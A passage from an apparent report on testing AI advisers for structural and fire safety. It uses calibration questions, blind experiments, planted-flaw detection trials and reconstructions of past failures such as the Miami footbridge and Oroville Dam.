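| a crack on another steel bridge grew by 10 mm, some years ago? | The owner's unpublished records |
| a crack in a crane girder grows by 10 mm, starting today? | The crane operator's future readings |
| a crack in a crane girder grew by 10 mm, some years ago? | The crane operator's unpublished records |

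The questions evaluators manage to find are usually of the second and third kinds. For a dam, an equivalent question might be how many days a leak at another dam takes to double.

Twenty seed questions would be a reasonable minimum. They should come from different owners, years and types of steel, so that one unusual summer or traffic diversion doesn't affect them all. The tester should turn off web access and use records that no model could have seen in training. For comparison, bridge engineers should answer the same questions from the same files.

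A set of this size can expose severe overconfidence but often misses mild overconfidence. Suppose the tester rejects any adviser whose 90% ranges miss the true value on five or more of 20 independent seed questions. A perfectly calibrated adviser would fail about 4% of the time. An adviser whose ranges contain the true value 36% of the time, like the average expert in the aircraft study, would almost certainly fail. An adviser whose ranges contain it 70% of the time would pass about 24% of the time, and one whose ranges contain it 80% of the time would pass about 63% of the time.

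If the adviser passed and its ranges were narrow enough to be useful, the owner could reasonably use them to plan inspections of similar cracks on similar bridges. The owner could also decide how much weight to give the adviser compared with the engineers who took the same test. The owner would have to repeat the test for each new version of the model.

Passing would be weaker evidence about when the member will break, because the seed questions all concern slow crack growth and a crack can behave very differently shortly before the steel fractures. The levee study had the same problem when it used questions about sliding to judge answers about erosion.

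The test also covers only fairly common surprises, outcomes with about a 1 in 20 chance at each end of the range. The European target for ordinary structures is a failure probability of about 1 in 14,000 over 50 years. Two advisers could give the same 5%, 50% and 95% values for every seed question, and so get identical scores, yet disagree a hundredfold about the probability of a failure that rare.

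## Blind tests on real fires, loaded structures and planted flaws

A bridge owner repairs a cracked member before it breaks, but a laboratory can break a similar one on purpose. Engineers load beams until they collapse, burn furnished rooms and put flaws into steel for inspectors to find. If an AI adviser records its prediction before such a test, the evaluator can check it against the result without relying on a calculation or an expert's opinion.

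### What the predictor is allowed to know

In *On a priori, blind and open comparisons between theory and experiment*, Beard (2000) sorts comparisons between predictions and experiments into three types. In an a priori comparison, the predictor has only a description of the set-up, such as a plan of the room and a list of its furniture. In a blind comparison, the predictor also has some measurements from the test, such as how much heat the fire gave off, but not the result to be predicted. In an open comparison, the predictor has seen the results.

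Fire engineers don't use the word "blind" consistently. Rein (2008), in *'a priori' vs 'a posteriori' modelling debate*, treats "a priori" and "blind" as synonyms. A developer of the fire model under discussion replied that an American standard uses "blind" when modellers get a basic description and "specified" when they get the most complete one. Reports of blind tests should therefore list exactly what information the predictors received.

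Rein complained that most checks of fire models were open, although engineers use the models to design for fires that nobody has measured. As with seed questions, a test of a language model can become open by accident if the model's training data include the published results, as they probably do for all the fires and beams in this section.

The developer also argued that blind tests of complicated fires do little to improve a model, because when the prediction is wrong, nobody can tell whether the error came from the physics, the data on the furniture or the user. The developer preferred to start with a gas burner of known output and add real furniture last, but accepted that blind tests can help users and fire authorities. An engineer deciding whether to rely on an AI adviser is in the same position as those users, and needs to know how well the whole process works.

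### A furnished flat in Glasgow

In 2006, researchers set fire to a furnished flat in a tower block in Dalmarnock, Glasgow. Rein, Torero and colleagues asked other modellers to predict the fire, and seven teams submitted ten simulations (*A Priori Modelling of Fire Test One*, 2007).

The teams received the dimensions of the flat, a measured layout of the furniture, about 50 photographs and the heat output of a replica sofa burned in a laboratory. They also knew that someone would break a window 840 seconds after ignition. Flashover, when nearly everything in a room that can burn ignites almost at once, happened after 300 seconds, and its timing was one of the main things the teams had to predict.

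| Predicted time to flashover | Simulations | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 77–200 seconds | 4 | 100–223 seconds too early |
| 720–850 seconds | 5 | 420–550 seconds too late |
| Never | 1 | Missed it altogether |

Six of the ten simulations overestimated the time available to escape from the flat by at least seven minutes.

Chance variation between fires can't explain errors of this size. The researchers burned a second, almost identical flat, and the fire developed in much the same way. *Round-robin study of a priori modelling predictions of the Dalmarnock Fire Test* concludes that the predictions varied far more than the results would be expected to if the experiment were repeated.

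The choice of program explains little of the scatter, because eight of the ten simulations used the Fire Dynamics Simulator (FDS). Rein and colleagues attribute the scatter mainly to the users' assumptions, especially about how the fire would spread from the sofa to other furniture and how much air it would get. An AI adviser that sets up a simulation has to make the same choices, so testing only the program would miss most of the error.

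Reporting only the average prediction would hide these disagreements and make the modellers look accurate. Predicted peak temperatures ranged from 211 to 1,170°C, but their average, 828°C, was only 10% above the measured 750°C.

The verdict on a single simulation also depended on what the tester measured. The simulation that best predicted the heat output, to within about 10%, put flashover two minutes too early and was badly wrong about the height of the smoke layer. The organisers' overall count varied too. In the written account, one simulation did very well and four came close, but in Rein and colleagues' slides, one did well and three did decently. Testers can avoid this by choosing the quantities and the pass mark before the test.

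The conditions were not strictly a priori, because the organisers gave the teams news reports of the fire and a five-minute video that showed it from outside. This should have made the task easier, but the data on the sofa was misleading. In the real fire, a blanket hung from the sofa into the burning wastepaper basket, but the replica had none. When researchers later burned a sofa with a blanket, the fire grew about three times as fast by the usual measure. An evaluator who gives an AI adviser a flawed description should not blame the adviser for all of the resulting error.

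Some engineers also questioned whether the exercise resembled their work. One who replied to Rein pointed out that designers can't know what furniture a building will contain over its lifetime, so they choose a severe "design fire" instead of predicting a real one. The Dalmarnock teams had to give their best forecast, without safety factors. The five late predictions were 2.4 to 2.8 times the true time to flashover, though, so an escape plan based on them would have needed a safety factor at least that large. An evaluator could ask an AI adviser for both a best estimate and a recommended design time, and mark them separately.

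### Modelling with the results in hand

Some of the same researchers later simulated the fire again, this time with all the measurements available. *Modelling of the Growth Phase of Dalmarnock Fire Test One*, by Rein, Jahn and Torero, covers only the period before flashover. They reconstructed the fire's heat output from further laboratory tests, then adjusted uncertain settings until the simulation agreed acceptably with the measurements.

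After the adjustments, the simulated average temperature of the hot smoke was within 10 to 50% of the measured value. Most of the original simulations had overestimated it by 20 to 500%. Simulated temperatures at particular points in the room were still off by 20 to 200%.

The improvement is weak evidence that the model would predict another fire. With enough adjustable settings, a modeller can often match a known result, sometimes because two errors cancel out. This may have happened in the study. FDS divides a room into cells, and smaller cells should normally give a more accurate answer, but simulations with cells of 15 or 20 centimetres matched the measurements better than those with cells of 5 or 10.

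AI developers can make the same kind of adjustments by changing the instructions or examples they give a model. If they do this while looking at the results of twenty old fire tests, the model's final score on those tests is weak evidence of how well it will do on a new fire. The evaluator should keep some tests hidden until the developer has finished making changes.

### One steel beam, twelve calculations and sixteen laboratories

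Poor predictions can come from poor inputs or poor modelling, and a two-stage test helps to separate the two causes. *Assessment of methods for calculating fire resistance of a steel beam* (Skejić, Rogić and colleagues, 2018) describes such a test, which a Swedish research institute organised with 12 institutions. The task was to calculate how long an unprotected steel beam would last in a furnace. The beam spanned 5.2 metres and carried two loads of 100 kilonewtons.

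In the first stage, participants had the standard temperature curve for such tests and the nominal strength of the steel. In the second, they also had the measured furnace and beam temperatures and the steel's measured strength, which was 26% above the nominal value. The laboratory had stopped the test when the beam failed, so the organisers extended the temperature records with assumed values to hide the time of failure. The second stage was blind by Beard's definition, although Lange and Boström call it "a posteriori" in *A Priori Round Robin Study of the Calculated Response*.

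Sixteen laboratories also tested two beams of this kind each. *Uncertainties in determination of fire resistance by experimental testing and by calculation*, by Dumont, Gernay and Franssen, compares the laboratories' results with the calculations.

| | Average time to failure | Uncertainty at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations, first stage | 24 min 50 s | ±35% |
| Calculations, second stage | 28 min 41 s | ±16% |
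| Furnace tests | 31 min 37 s | ±11% |

Using the measured temperatures and strength removed about half of the spread. Some participants dropped out after the first stage, but this doesn't explain the improvement. Among the 12 calculations that Skejić and colleagues list for both stages, the standard deviation fell from 18% of the average in the first stage to 9.7% in the second. For the whole group, it was 17% in the first stage.

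The last row of the table limits how much accuracy an evaluator can require of an AI adviser. If laboratories that follow the same standard differ by about 11%, a prediction 5% away from one laboratory's result is as good as anyone could expect.

The error in a prediction also depends on how failure is defined. In the test that Skejić and colleagues describe, after 26 minutes the beam exceeded the limit on how fast it could sag, and after 31 minutes it exceeded the limit on how far. The European standard counts the beam as failed once it has exceeded both limits, which happened at 31 minutes, but Skejić and colleagues use 26 in their comparisons. A prediction of 29 minutes would be three minutes late by their figure and two minutes early by the standard.

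On either definition, one common method was unsafe. Skejić and colleagues used the simple formulas in the European design code, with the steel's measured strength, and calculated that the beam would last 41 minutes. An AI adviser that applied those formulas perfectly would overestimate the beam's endurance by at least ten minutes. This matters in practice because calculations count as much as tests in certifying some building products in Europe, as Lange and Boström note in *Results of a Post Test Round Robin of the Calculated Response*.

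An evaluator could run the same two stages with an AI adviser. If its prediction improves greatly once it has the measured values, the engineer should spend money on measuring the steel and the likely temperatures. If the prediction hardly improves, the problem is probably in how the adviser models the beam.

### The Toronto and Berkeley beam contests

Universities have also run public contests to predict the load at which very large concrete beams would break. In 2015, the University of Toronto tested a beam 4 metres deep, representing a slice of a very thick slab. Half of the beam had no stirrups, the vertical steel bars that resist diagonal cracks. *Prediction of Shear Failure of Large Beam Based on Fracture Mechanics* reports that the 66 entries for that half ranged from 250 to 3,773 kilonewtons, and that it failed at 685 kilonewtons. Cervenka, Cervenka and colleagues, who wrote the paper,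 had predicted 745 kilonewtons, which was 9% too high, and the organisers chose them as overall winners.

The University of California, Berkeley, held a similar contest in 2021, with 59 entrants and a beam 3.56 metres deep. The winner's prediction was 2.7% too high for the half without stirrups and 9.8% too low for the half with them.

The structural engineer Zdeněk Bažant and his group argue in *What We Can and Cannot Learn from a Single Shear Test* (Xu, Dönmez and colleagues, 2023) that such a contest is "essentially a lottery". They point out that the entrants knew little about the concrete beyond its specified compressive strength, and did not know its tensile strength or its fracture energy, the energy needed to extend a crack.

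Xu and colleagues showed how much the missing properties matter by simulating the Berkeley beam with three sets of values for them. All three sets were realistic and matched the same compressive strength. For the half without stirrups, the simulated failure loads were 3%, 36% and 79% too high. An entrant using this model could not have known which set was right.

They then estimated the chance that an entrant with so little information would come within 2.7% of the measured load. From a database of 784 earlier tests, they took the nine deepest beams, whose strengths had a standard deviation of about 22% of the average. They adjusted the average for the greater depth of the Berkeley beam, assumed a normal distribution, and found that 0.90% of it lay within 2.7% of the measured load. Other assumptions gave between 0.14% and 8.46%.

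A hit with a probability of 0.9% sounds like strong evidence of skill, but 59 people were trying. If they were all guessing independently, the chance of at least one such hit would be:

1 − (1 − 0.009)⁵⁹ ≈ 0.41

A winner this accurate would therefore appear in about two out of five such contests even if nobody had any skill. The chance is 8% with the lowest of the group's probabilities and more than 99% with the highest. The Toronto result is even easier to explain by luck. If 66 people had picked numbers at random between the lowest and highest entries, the chance that someone came as close as the winner would have been about 90%.

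These calculations have weaknesses, partly because entrants often use the same programs and codes. Their errors are therefore related, which makes a lucky hit by at least one of them less likely. The 0.9% also covers only the half without stirrups, and the Berkeley winner came fairly close on the other half. Cervenka and colleagues report that their model came within about 3% on a beam only 0.3 metres deep. Success on beams of such different sizes is harder to explain by luck.

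However, their main prediction depended on the simulation's settings. When they repeated the simulation after the contest with different types and sizes of element (the small pieces into which the program divides the beam), the predicted load varied from 603 to 906 kilonewtons. With the least favourable choice, their error would have been 32% instead of 9%.

Xu and colleagues also warn against concluding that the winning method is the best one. They say both winners used a simple analysis of the beam's cross-section without fracture mechanics, but Cervenka and colleagues, who won in Toronto, say their model was based on fracture mechanics. Tests on one or two beams are too few to show which method is better.

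The strongest reply to the complaint about missing data also comes from Cervenka and colleagues, who say that engineers in practice typically have only the compressive strength. A test that withholds the fracture energy is therefore realistic, but it should ask for a range instead of a single number. If strengths vary by 22% around the best estimate, a 90% range should extend about 36% either side of it. An AI adviser that gave this range and recommended designing for the lower end would be more useful than one that happened to name the right load.

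### Scoring an AI on more than one test

The same accuracy is much stronger evidence of skill when the evaluator chooses the AI adviser before the test. By the group's best estimate, one adviser named in advance has a 0.9% chance of coming within 2.7% by luck, compared with 41% for the best of 59. A developer loses this advantage if it asks the same model the question 59 times in different words and publishes the closest answer, because it is then also choosing the best of 59.

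Several tests separate skill from luck much better than one. Suppose a guesser knows the average strength of similar beams, and actual strengths vary around it with a standard deviation of 22%. The guess will be within 10% of the result about 35% of the time. A skilled adviser whose errors have a standard deviation of 8% will be that close about 79% of the time. If both predict the strengths of eight unrelated beams and need at least six predictions within 10% to pass, the skilled adviser passes 77% of the time and the guesser only 2.5%. But the chance that at least one of 59 independent guessers passes is 78%, so a contest needs far more than eight beams to identify a skilled winner.

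Like seed questions, the beams should be unrelated. Eight slices from the same batch of concrete would all share the same unknown fracture energy.

Test results can also be ambiguous. In a contest held by TU Delft, a Dutch university, one of the two beams reached a first peak load, lost strength as a joint between its parts cracked, and then carried increasing load until the concrete crushed. The organisers used the first peak as the reference but added a second scoring method that also accepted the later peak. The three best entries scored the same under both methods, but in a closer contest the choice of method could have decided the winner.

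### Planted flaws and the 29-specimen rule

Damage detection is easier to test repeatedly than collapse prediction. A tester can prepare dozens of steel specimens with cracks of known size, mix them with sound ones and ask an inspector or an image model which are cracked. This test measures the probability of detection, which AFGROW, a source of guidance on cracks in aircraft, defines as the proportion of all cracks of a given size that the inspection system will detect when used by representative inspectors.

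Testers often plot this probability as a curve, because larger cracks are usually easier to find. Suppose an image model finds cracks of length a, in millimetres, with probability:

POD(a) = (a/10)² / [1 + (a/10)²]

It then finds 20% of cracks that are 5 millimetres long, 50% at 10 millimetres, 90% at 30 millimetres and 94% at 40 millimetres. A single score would depend on the specimens. The model would find about 94% of the cracks if all were 40 millimetres long, but only 72% if half were 10 millimetres long instead. An owner needs the curve to know which cracks the model is likely to miss, and how long they would take to become dangerous.

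Fitting a whole curve requires an assumption about its shape. The alternative is to test a single crack size, as NASA, the US space agency, has done to qualify its suppliers' inspections. Generazio, in *Directed Design of Experiments for Validating Probability of Detection Capability*, describes the usual requirement, which is to show with 95% confidence that the inspector finds at least 90% of such cracks. Finding 29 out of 29 is enough. An inspector who finds exactly 90% would succeed on all 29 with probability:

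0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

This is just under 5%. With 28 specimens, it would be 5.2%, slightly too high. The rule of three comes from the same calculation, applied to failed structures instead of missed cracks. A tester who decides beforehand to allow one miss needs 46 specimens, or 61 to allow two.

Many good inspectors would fail under this rule. An inspector who finds 95% of cracks has only a 23% chance of finding all 29, and one who finds 99% still fails a quarter of the time. Such high failure rates encourage repeated attempts, which weaken the evidence. If a developer submits ten versions of an image model, each of which finds exactly 90% of cracks and makes independent mistakes, there is a 38% chance that at least one will pass.

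A model can find all 29 cracked specimens by calling every specimen cracked, so Generazio recommends including specimens without flaws to measure false calls. If the model makes no false calls on 29 sound specimens, its false call rate could still be as high as 10%. For a bridge owner with 10,000 sound members, that could mean 1,000 unnecessary investigations. NASA's guidance for tests with fewer than 29 flawed specimens also includes a check for false calls.

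A method that passes a test on cracks of one size may still miss larger ones. Generazio's example is an electrical probe, which may become less reliable when a crack is longer than the area the probe covers. An image model might also miss a crack that runs across the whole photograph, because the crack looks like the edge of a plate. The tester therefore has to include larger cracks too.

The 29 specimens must also be separate trials. Twenty-nine photographs of the same crack are close to a single trial, because an image model that detects the crack once will probably detect it every time. The flaws should also be realistic, since a clean saw cut is easier to see than a fatigue crack under paint and dirt.

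### What human inspectors miss

People are the obvious standard of comparison, but their visual inspections are less reliable than many owners assume. In 2001, the US Federal Highway Administration published a study in which 49 state bridge inspectors examined the same bridges and rated the condition of their main parts from 0 to 9. The study estimated that only about 68% of ratings would fall within one point of the average. It also found that close-up visual inspections were unlikely to detect the kinds of defect they were meant to find.

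An image model that misses many cracks could still be better than current practice, but showing this requires testing people and the model on the same specimens. Inspectors' records make a poor answer key, because a model would be marked wrong for finding a crack that nobody had noticed. Planted flaws avoid this problem because the tester knows they are there.

Nuclear plants rely on ultrasonic inspection to find cracks inside thick metal, and realistic test pieces are expensive. The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ) therefore combines test-piece trials, some of them blind, with a written technical case for why the inspection should work. In 2021, it published a recommended practice for inspection systems that use machine learning.

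### AI forecasts of real fires

NIST has built AI models to warn firefighters of flashover. Heat detectors fail long before a room is hot enough for flashover, so a model has to infer conditions there from the detector's earlier readings and from detectors in other rooms. NIST's *How AI Could Alert Firefighters of Imminent Danger* describes the first of these models, P-Flash.

Burning thousands of houses to train P-Flash was not feasible, so the researchers simulated 5,041 fires in a one-storey, three-bedroom house. They used 4,033 to train the model, 504 to tune it and 504 for the final test. P-Flash correctly predicted flashover one minute ahead in about 86% of the test fires. Most of its errors were warnings that came too early, which is safer than warning too late.

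The researchers then tested P-Flash on measurements from 13 real fires, which a safety organisation had set in a house with the same layout. It now had to predict flashover up to 30 seconds ahead. It did well when the fire began in an open area such as the kitchen or living room, but it almost never predicted flashover when the fire began in a bedroom with the door closed.

The simulations were probably the cause. Many of the experiments they were based on took place in open laboratories, where heat escapes easily. In the real house, temperatures rose nearly twice as fast. The 504 test fires could not reveal this problem because they came from the same simulator as the training fires. Adding more of them would have made the 86% estimate more precise but would not have exposed the error.

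The 13 fires revealed a serious weakness in P-Flash, but even 13 correct predictions would have been too few to show that it was safe. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate would still have been about 21%.

A later model, FlashNet, works across 17 types of home. According to NIST's *AI May Come to the Rescue of Future Firefighters* (2022), the researchers simulated more than 41,000 fires, and the model predicted flashover 30 seconds ahead with up to 92.1% accuracy. It also missed fewer flashovers than five other models, including P-Flash. This result shows that FlashNet works better on unfamiliar floor plans, but all the fires were again simulated, so it doesn't show whether the model would work in a real bedroom with the door shut. One of its developers said that building and burning real structures was "a must" before firefighters could use it.

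### Predicting experiments before reading the results

Language models can also predict the results of experiments from written descriptions. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about the outcomes of real experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Specialists described each experiment and what the scientists measured, but left out the result. The questions cover only studies published after March 2025, so that the models would not have seen the answers in training. None of the experiments came from structural or fire engineering, but the method would transfer easily.

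The best of the 15 models answered 26% of the questions correctly, the worst 14%, and human experts about 20%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

Experts and models differed more in how well their own ratings indicated which predictions to trust. Sehwag and colleagues asked both to rate how feasible it was to predict each outcome without doing the experiment. Experts were right about 5% of the time on the outcomes they rated least feasible to predict, and about 80% of the time on those they rated most feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave.

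For safety advice, the ability to identify correct predictions in advance could matter more than the overall score. Suppose two AI advisers each predict the results of 100 beam tests, and each gets 20 right. If one can identify 15 of its correct predictions before the tests, an engineer can use those and order physical tests for the other 85. If the second adviser can't identify any, the engineer would have to test all 100.

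A model trained in 2026 may have learned from the papers behind SciPredict, so an evaluator would do better to ask about tests that laboratories have scheduled but not yet run. The AI adviser would receive the drawings and material data for a beam, predict its failure load with a 90% range, and judge whether the test was necessary. Before the laboratory loaded the beam to failure, the evaluator would store these answers where nobody could change them.

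## Reconstructing past failures

In a reconstruction, evaluators give an AI adviser only the information that was available before a past failure and check what it would have advised. That information may include contradictory emails, mislabelled photographs and a confident opinion from the structure's designer, unlike the clear drawings and measured materials that come with a laboratory beam. Because the structure has already failed, evaluators don't have to wait to learn the outcome. The main difficulty is keeping knowledge of the failure out of the test.

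### A protocol for reconstruction

Before opening any files, the tester should choose the failures by a fixed rule, such as taking every bridge collapse that the NTSB investigated in a given decade. A tester who picks cases by hand will tend to pick those with obvious warning signs.

For each case, the tester sets a cut-off date before the failure and removes every document written after that date. The tester can keep a photograph of a crack taken two days before a collapse, but removes an investigator's later description of the crack.

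Like a test with planted flaws, a test based on past failures should include sound cases, in the form of comparable structures that didn't fail. Their files should look like those of the structures that did. Investigators collect documents about the part that broke, so a file copied from an accident inquiry may reveal the answer even if every page in it predates the collapse. Ideally, someone who doesn't know what happened to any of the structures assembles all the files.

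The adviser works without web access and gets each file several times in separate sessions, because its answers may vary. The tester stores every answer with the version of the model that gave it. People who don't know the outcomes then mark the advice on a fixed form, recording whether the adviser let people stay on or under the structure, which part it said to check, and how soon. Someone else compares the completed forms with what happened.

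### The Florida bridge on the morning of March 15, 2018

On March 10, 2018, a crew in Miami set the 53-metre concrete main span of a footbridge across an eight-lane road beside Florida International University. The span was a truss whose diagonal members joined the deck to a canopy above. It fell five days later, killing a worker and five people in vehicles. The NTSB report *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019) attributes the collapse to errors in the designer's calculations for the joint where the northernmost diagonal met the deck.

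That joint had been cracking for three weeks. At 9 a.m. on the day of the collapse, engineers from the design firm, FIGG, met with the university, the contractor, the inspection firm and the state transportation department to discuss the cracks. The table lists what the file contained by then.

| Known by the time of the meeting | What an adviser could conclude |
|---|---|
| Workers had heard a loud crack on February 24 as they removed the temporary supports, and had found damage at the joint | The damage began when the span first carried its own weight |
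| Photographs showed cracks 8 to 10 centimetres deep | Florida's specifications generally class cracks deeper than 13 millimetres as structural |
| The cracking had worsened after the crew released two steel rods inside the diagonal on March 10 | The joint was still deteriorating |
| The truss had a single line of diagonals | If the joint failed, the whole span would fall |
| FIGG's analysis had not reproduced the damage | Nobody could say how much strength was left |
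| No independent engineer had reviewed that analysis | An error in it could easily have gone unnoticed |

FIGG's lead engineer said at the meeting that the cracks raised no safety concern. The firm advised tightening the two rods again, building the next part of the bridge quickly and designing temporary steelwork to relieve the joint. The road stayed open. The crew had just finished tightening the rods when the span fell at about 1:46 p.m.

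According to the NTSB, the parties never discussed closing the road, clearing workers off the bridge or propping up the span. An adviser given this file should have immediately recommended all three and told the crew to leave the rods alone until someone had explained the cracks and an independent engineer had checked the explanation. Ayub (2019) sets out similar steps in *Investigation of March 15, 2018 Pedestrian Bridge Collapse at Florida International University*, a report for the US workplace safety regulator.

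Both investigations drew up their lists after the collapse, but the grounds for this advice existed before it. The state's definition of a structural crack was already in force, and FIGG had said that its analysis didn't reproduce the damage. The adviser could have given this advice without finding the design error. Closing the road was also a realistic option, since the authorities had closed it completely to install the span.

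An adviser could also have checked the plan to tighten the rods. The diagonal met the deck at about 32 degrees, so a tension T in the rods would push the joint outwards with a force of T × cos 32°, or 0.85T, and clamp it together with T × sin 32°, or 0.53T. FIGG used a friction coefficient of 1 in its calculations, so the clamping would add at most 0.53T of resistance against 0.85T of extra push.

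This simple calculation doesn't settle the matter, because it also implies that releasing the rods on March 10 should have helped, yet the cracking got worse. That is why FIGG wanted to tension them again. The NTSB replies that the concrete had cracked and shifted in the meantime, so restoring the tension could not repair the joint. A marker should give credit to an adviser that recognized both arguments and concluded that the operation was too uncertain to attempt above traffic.

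Evaluators should fail advice to go ahead carefully and watch the cracks. FIGG had told the contractor to stop if the cracks grew, and an inspector on the deck saw no growth in the diagonal during the work.

It is hard to limit even a file as well documented as this one to what was known before the collapse. The inspection firm wrote its minutes of the meeting from handwritten notes a couple of days after the collapse. According to these minutes, the inspectors said that the cracks had lengthened daily. FIGG later supplied a "corrected" version, in which the inspectors and the contractor reported only small changes. A tester could run the case once with each version. Good advice would be the same both times, because the photographs and the unexplained damage don't depend on the minutes.

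The tester can also set earlier cut-off dates. On February 13, the inspectors reported small cracks in two other diagonals, and FIGG replied that these were a temporary effect of the construction sequence. According to the NTSB, the bridge's distress began on February 24, so an adviser that demanded an evacuation over the earlier cracks would have raised a false alarm.

The test is harder if the cut-off is February 2017, the date of FIGG's final calculations. FIGG calculated an outward force on the joint of about 4,350 kilonewtons and a joint strength of about 6,090. Another of its computer models gave a force of about 8,850, but that model represented the finished bridge, where neighbouring parts would have shared the load, so the figure didn't apply directly to the span on its own. An adviser should still have asked why two models of the same joint differed by a factor of two. Good advice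 at that stage could have saved the bridge, whereas by March 15, 2018, the priority was to get people away from it.

### What the reviewers at Oroville had on file

The engineers in Florida had days to react, while reviewers at Oroville Dam in California, the tallest dam in the United States, had almost fifty years. In February 2017, water flowing down the main spillway got beneath its concrete floor and lifted a section, exposing weak rock that quickly washed away. The reservoir then rose until it flowed over the emergency spillway for the first time. The hillside below eroded so fast that the authorities ordered an evacuation.

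The dam had been through regular inspections, reviews every five years from 1973, and sessions in 2004, 2009 and 2014 at which specialists listed the ways it might fail. The Independent Forensic Team (2018), six specialists whom the dam's owner had to engage after the incident, found that the 2014 session had essentially identified the failure that later began on the main spillway. The participants ruled it out because they thought it would not release the reservoir, mainly because they expected the rock not to erode.

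The owner's own records contradicted that belief. Before the dam was built, geologists had described deeply weathered rock. In a 2009 report, the owner estimated how much of the hillside might wash away and assumed about a metre of loose material. A table in the same report listed soil and weathered rock up to 11 metres deep.

The Independent Forensic Team doubts that more frequent inspections would have helped. Inspectors had reported cracks in the floor slab and heavy flow from the drains beneath it since 1969, and everyone came to regard both as normal. The team found no sign that anyone had reviewed the slab's design, construction and performance together in detail. A panel for the federal regulator, FERC (2018), also examined the inspections and the sessions on potential failures, and recommended improvements.

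An evaluator could test an adviser on the Oroville case twice, with different sets of files. The first set would contain only the recent reviews, and an adviser that accepted their description of the rock would be making an understandable mistake. The second set would add the original borehole records. An adviser that still called the rock sound would have missed a contradiction it could have found.

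Comparable structures also matter when reconstructing a failure. The Independent Forensic Team compared Oroville's main spillway with 110 others designed between about 1955 and 1975, and placed its design around the middle of the range or somewhat below. An adviser that condemned Oroville for poor design in general would therefore have had to condemn dozens of others. The design was unusual in that its drains took up part of the slab's thickness. Only about 8% of the other designs had this feature, and in all of those the drains took up a smaller share.

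The team says it tried to avoid hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened, but it calls the slab's failure "inevitable". The spillway had been in use since 1969, so in a fair test the adviser would have to say whether the slab was vulnerable and what to investigate, but not predict the year it would fail.

A tester can also end the record partway through the emergency. At about 7 p.m. on February 10, managers cut the flow down the damaged spillway from 65,000 to 55,000 cubic feet per second. Some feared that high water in the river would flood the power plant. The water beside the plant was already falling, and several people involved were surprised when the team told them so months later. An adviser with the same readings should have pointed out the falling water before the reservoir overflowed.

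### The Morandi Bridge and the search for a signal

Investigators who know the outcome can also disagree about whether there was any warning. The Morandi Bridge in Genoa, Italy, collapsed on August 14, 2018, killing 43 people. Radar satellites had taken images of it for years, and researchers can compare such images to measure movements of a few millimetres.

Milillo, Giardina and colleagues (2019) reported in *Pre-Collapse Space Geodetic Observations of Critical Infrastructure* that three points on the section that fell began moving much faster on March 12, 2017, seventeen months before the collapse. All three were near where the cables met the deck. The fastest went from 10 to 70 millimetres a year, with a margin of error of 2.8.

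In *Comment on "Pre-Collapse Space Geodetic Observations of Critical Infrastructure"* (2020), Lanari, Reale and colleagues processed the same Italian satellite images with two other methods. They measured more points on the bridge but found none of the large movements.

In their *Reply to Lanari, R., et al.* (2020), Milillo and colleagues argue that standard methods could not have found the bridge movements they had reported. Those methods measure movement against a fixed point on the ground and expect it to follow a simple pattern. A suspended deck sways with wind and traffic, so its movement looks like noise. Milillo and colleagues used a reference point on the bridge itself, so that much of the swaying would cancel out. They acknowledge that other Italian groups had used the same software in the standard way without getting their result.

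Using a reference point on the deck makes physical sense. But Milillo and colleagues already knew which section had fallen, and when, before they made their choices. An analyst who can vary the reference point, the filters and the points to examine may find an acceleration in the right place by chance. If each of 20 independent analyses had a 5% chance of finding such an acceleration, the chance that at least one would find it is about 64%.

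Milillo and colleagues may have tried far fewer. They also compared the section that fell with the two similar sections beside it, and found that the fallen section had moved more. This check is useful but weak, because even if movement had nothing to do with the collapse, the section that fell would have moved the most one time in three.

Lanari and colleagues knew the outcome too. They found an isolated point moving by more than 15 millimetres a year and dismissed it as a probable false alarm, while Milillo and colleagues consider such signals worth investigating. Neither group can show from this one bridge how often such a signal precedes a collapse.

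Researchers could test the warning by fixing every setting of the 2019 method and having someone else apply it to unlabelled data from the Morandi Bridge and, say, 50 similar bridges that are still standing. If it flagged the Morandi Bridge and only one or two others, the warning would be credible. Without such a test, the signal may match the collapse partly because researchers were searching for a match, much as the Dalmarnock simulations improved once the modellers had the measurements.

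A tester who uses this case should give the AI adviser the satellite data that the bridge's owner could have obtained in July 2018, not the published graph of the three points, because the graph would show the adviser which part of the bridge to worry about.

### Keeping the outcome out of the test

Hindsight can affect how advice is marked as well as what goes into the case file. The NTSB calls the pace of cracking in the Florida bridge "clear evidence that the structure was progressing toward failure". Yet engineers from several organisations knew about the cracks, and none of them closed the road. They may have missed a clear warning, or the warning may have been less clear before the collapse. A tester can measure the effect of hindsight by giving the same file to two groups of engineers who don't know the case, and telling only one group that the bridge fell. Suppose the group told of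 the collapse puts the chance of failure within a week at 60% on average, and the other group puts it at 20%. Markers who know the outcome would then be too hard on an adviser that said 20%.

Famous cases make an adviser look better than it is, because a thorough investigation has usually already found the warning signs. Suppose a tester uses a fixed rule to select 40 failures, and 10 of them are famous. If the adviser catches 9 of the famous ones and 12 of the other 30, its sensitivity is 53%, but testing it only on the famous cases would give 90%.

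Language models pose a further problem because they may have been trained on the accident report. The report on the Florida bridge has been public since 2019, so a model that recommends closing the road may be using memorized facts about the collapse instead of reasoning from the cracks. Testers have three main remedies, and each needs its own check.

To disguise a past failure, the tester changes the name, place and dimensions in the file, and an engineer recalculates the forces so that the file still makes sense. This may not disguise the Florida bridge, because concrete trusses with a single line of diagonals are unusual. To check whether the adviser recognises it, the tester writes a safe twin of each file, in which the bridge looks the same but the cracks are hairline, have not grown for weeks and have an explanation that an independent engineer has confirmed. If the adviser warns about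 9 of 10 dangerous files and 8 of 10 safe twins, it is probably recognising the bridge or warning about everything, and its 90% sensitivity is weak evidence that it can tell dangerous cracks from harmless ones.

Owners, insurers and forensic engineers hold records of failures that never reached the press, and some industries collect confidential incident reports. The tester can check whether the model has already seen these records by giving it only the name and location of each structure and asking which of five parts failed. Across 20 structures, guessing would give about 4 correct answers, so 12 would suggest that the model had seen some of the records. The tester should also run the model where its developer can't keep the files, because later versions may otherwise be trained on them.

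**Failures after the training cutoff.** As in *SciPredict*, the tester uses only events that happened after the model's training ended. Developers sometimes update a model later, so the tester should confirm the cutoff by asking the model about news from the months before the collapse. This method best ensures that the model hasn't already read about the collapse, but it supplies few cases. With five suitable collapses a year, it would take almost six years to collect the 29 needed to show 90% sensitivity, even if the adviser caught every one.

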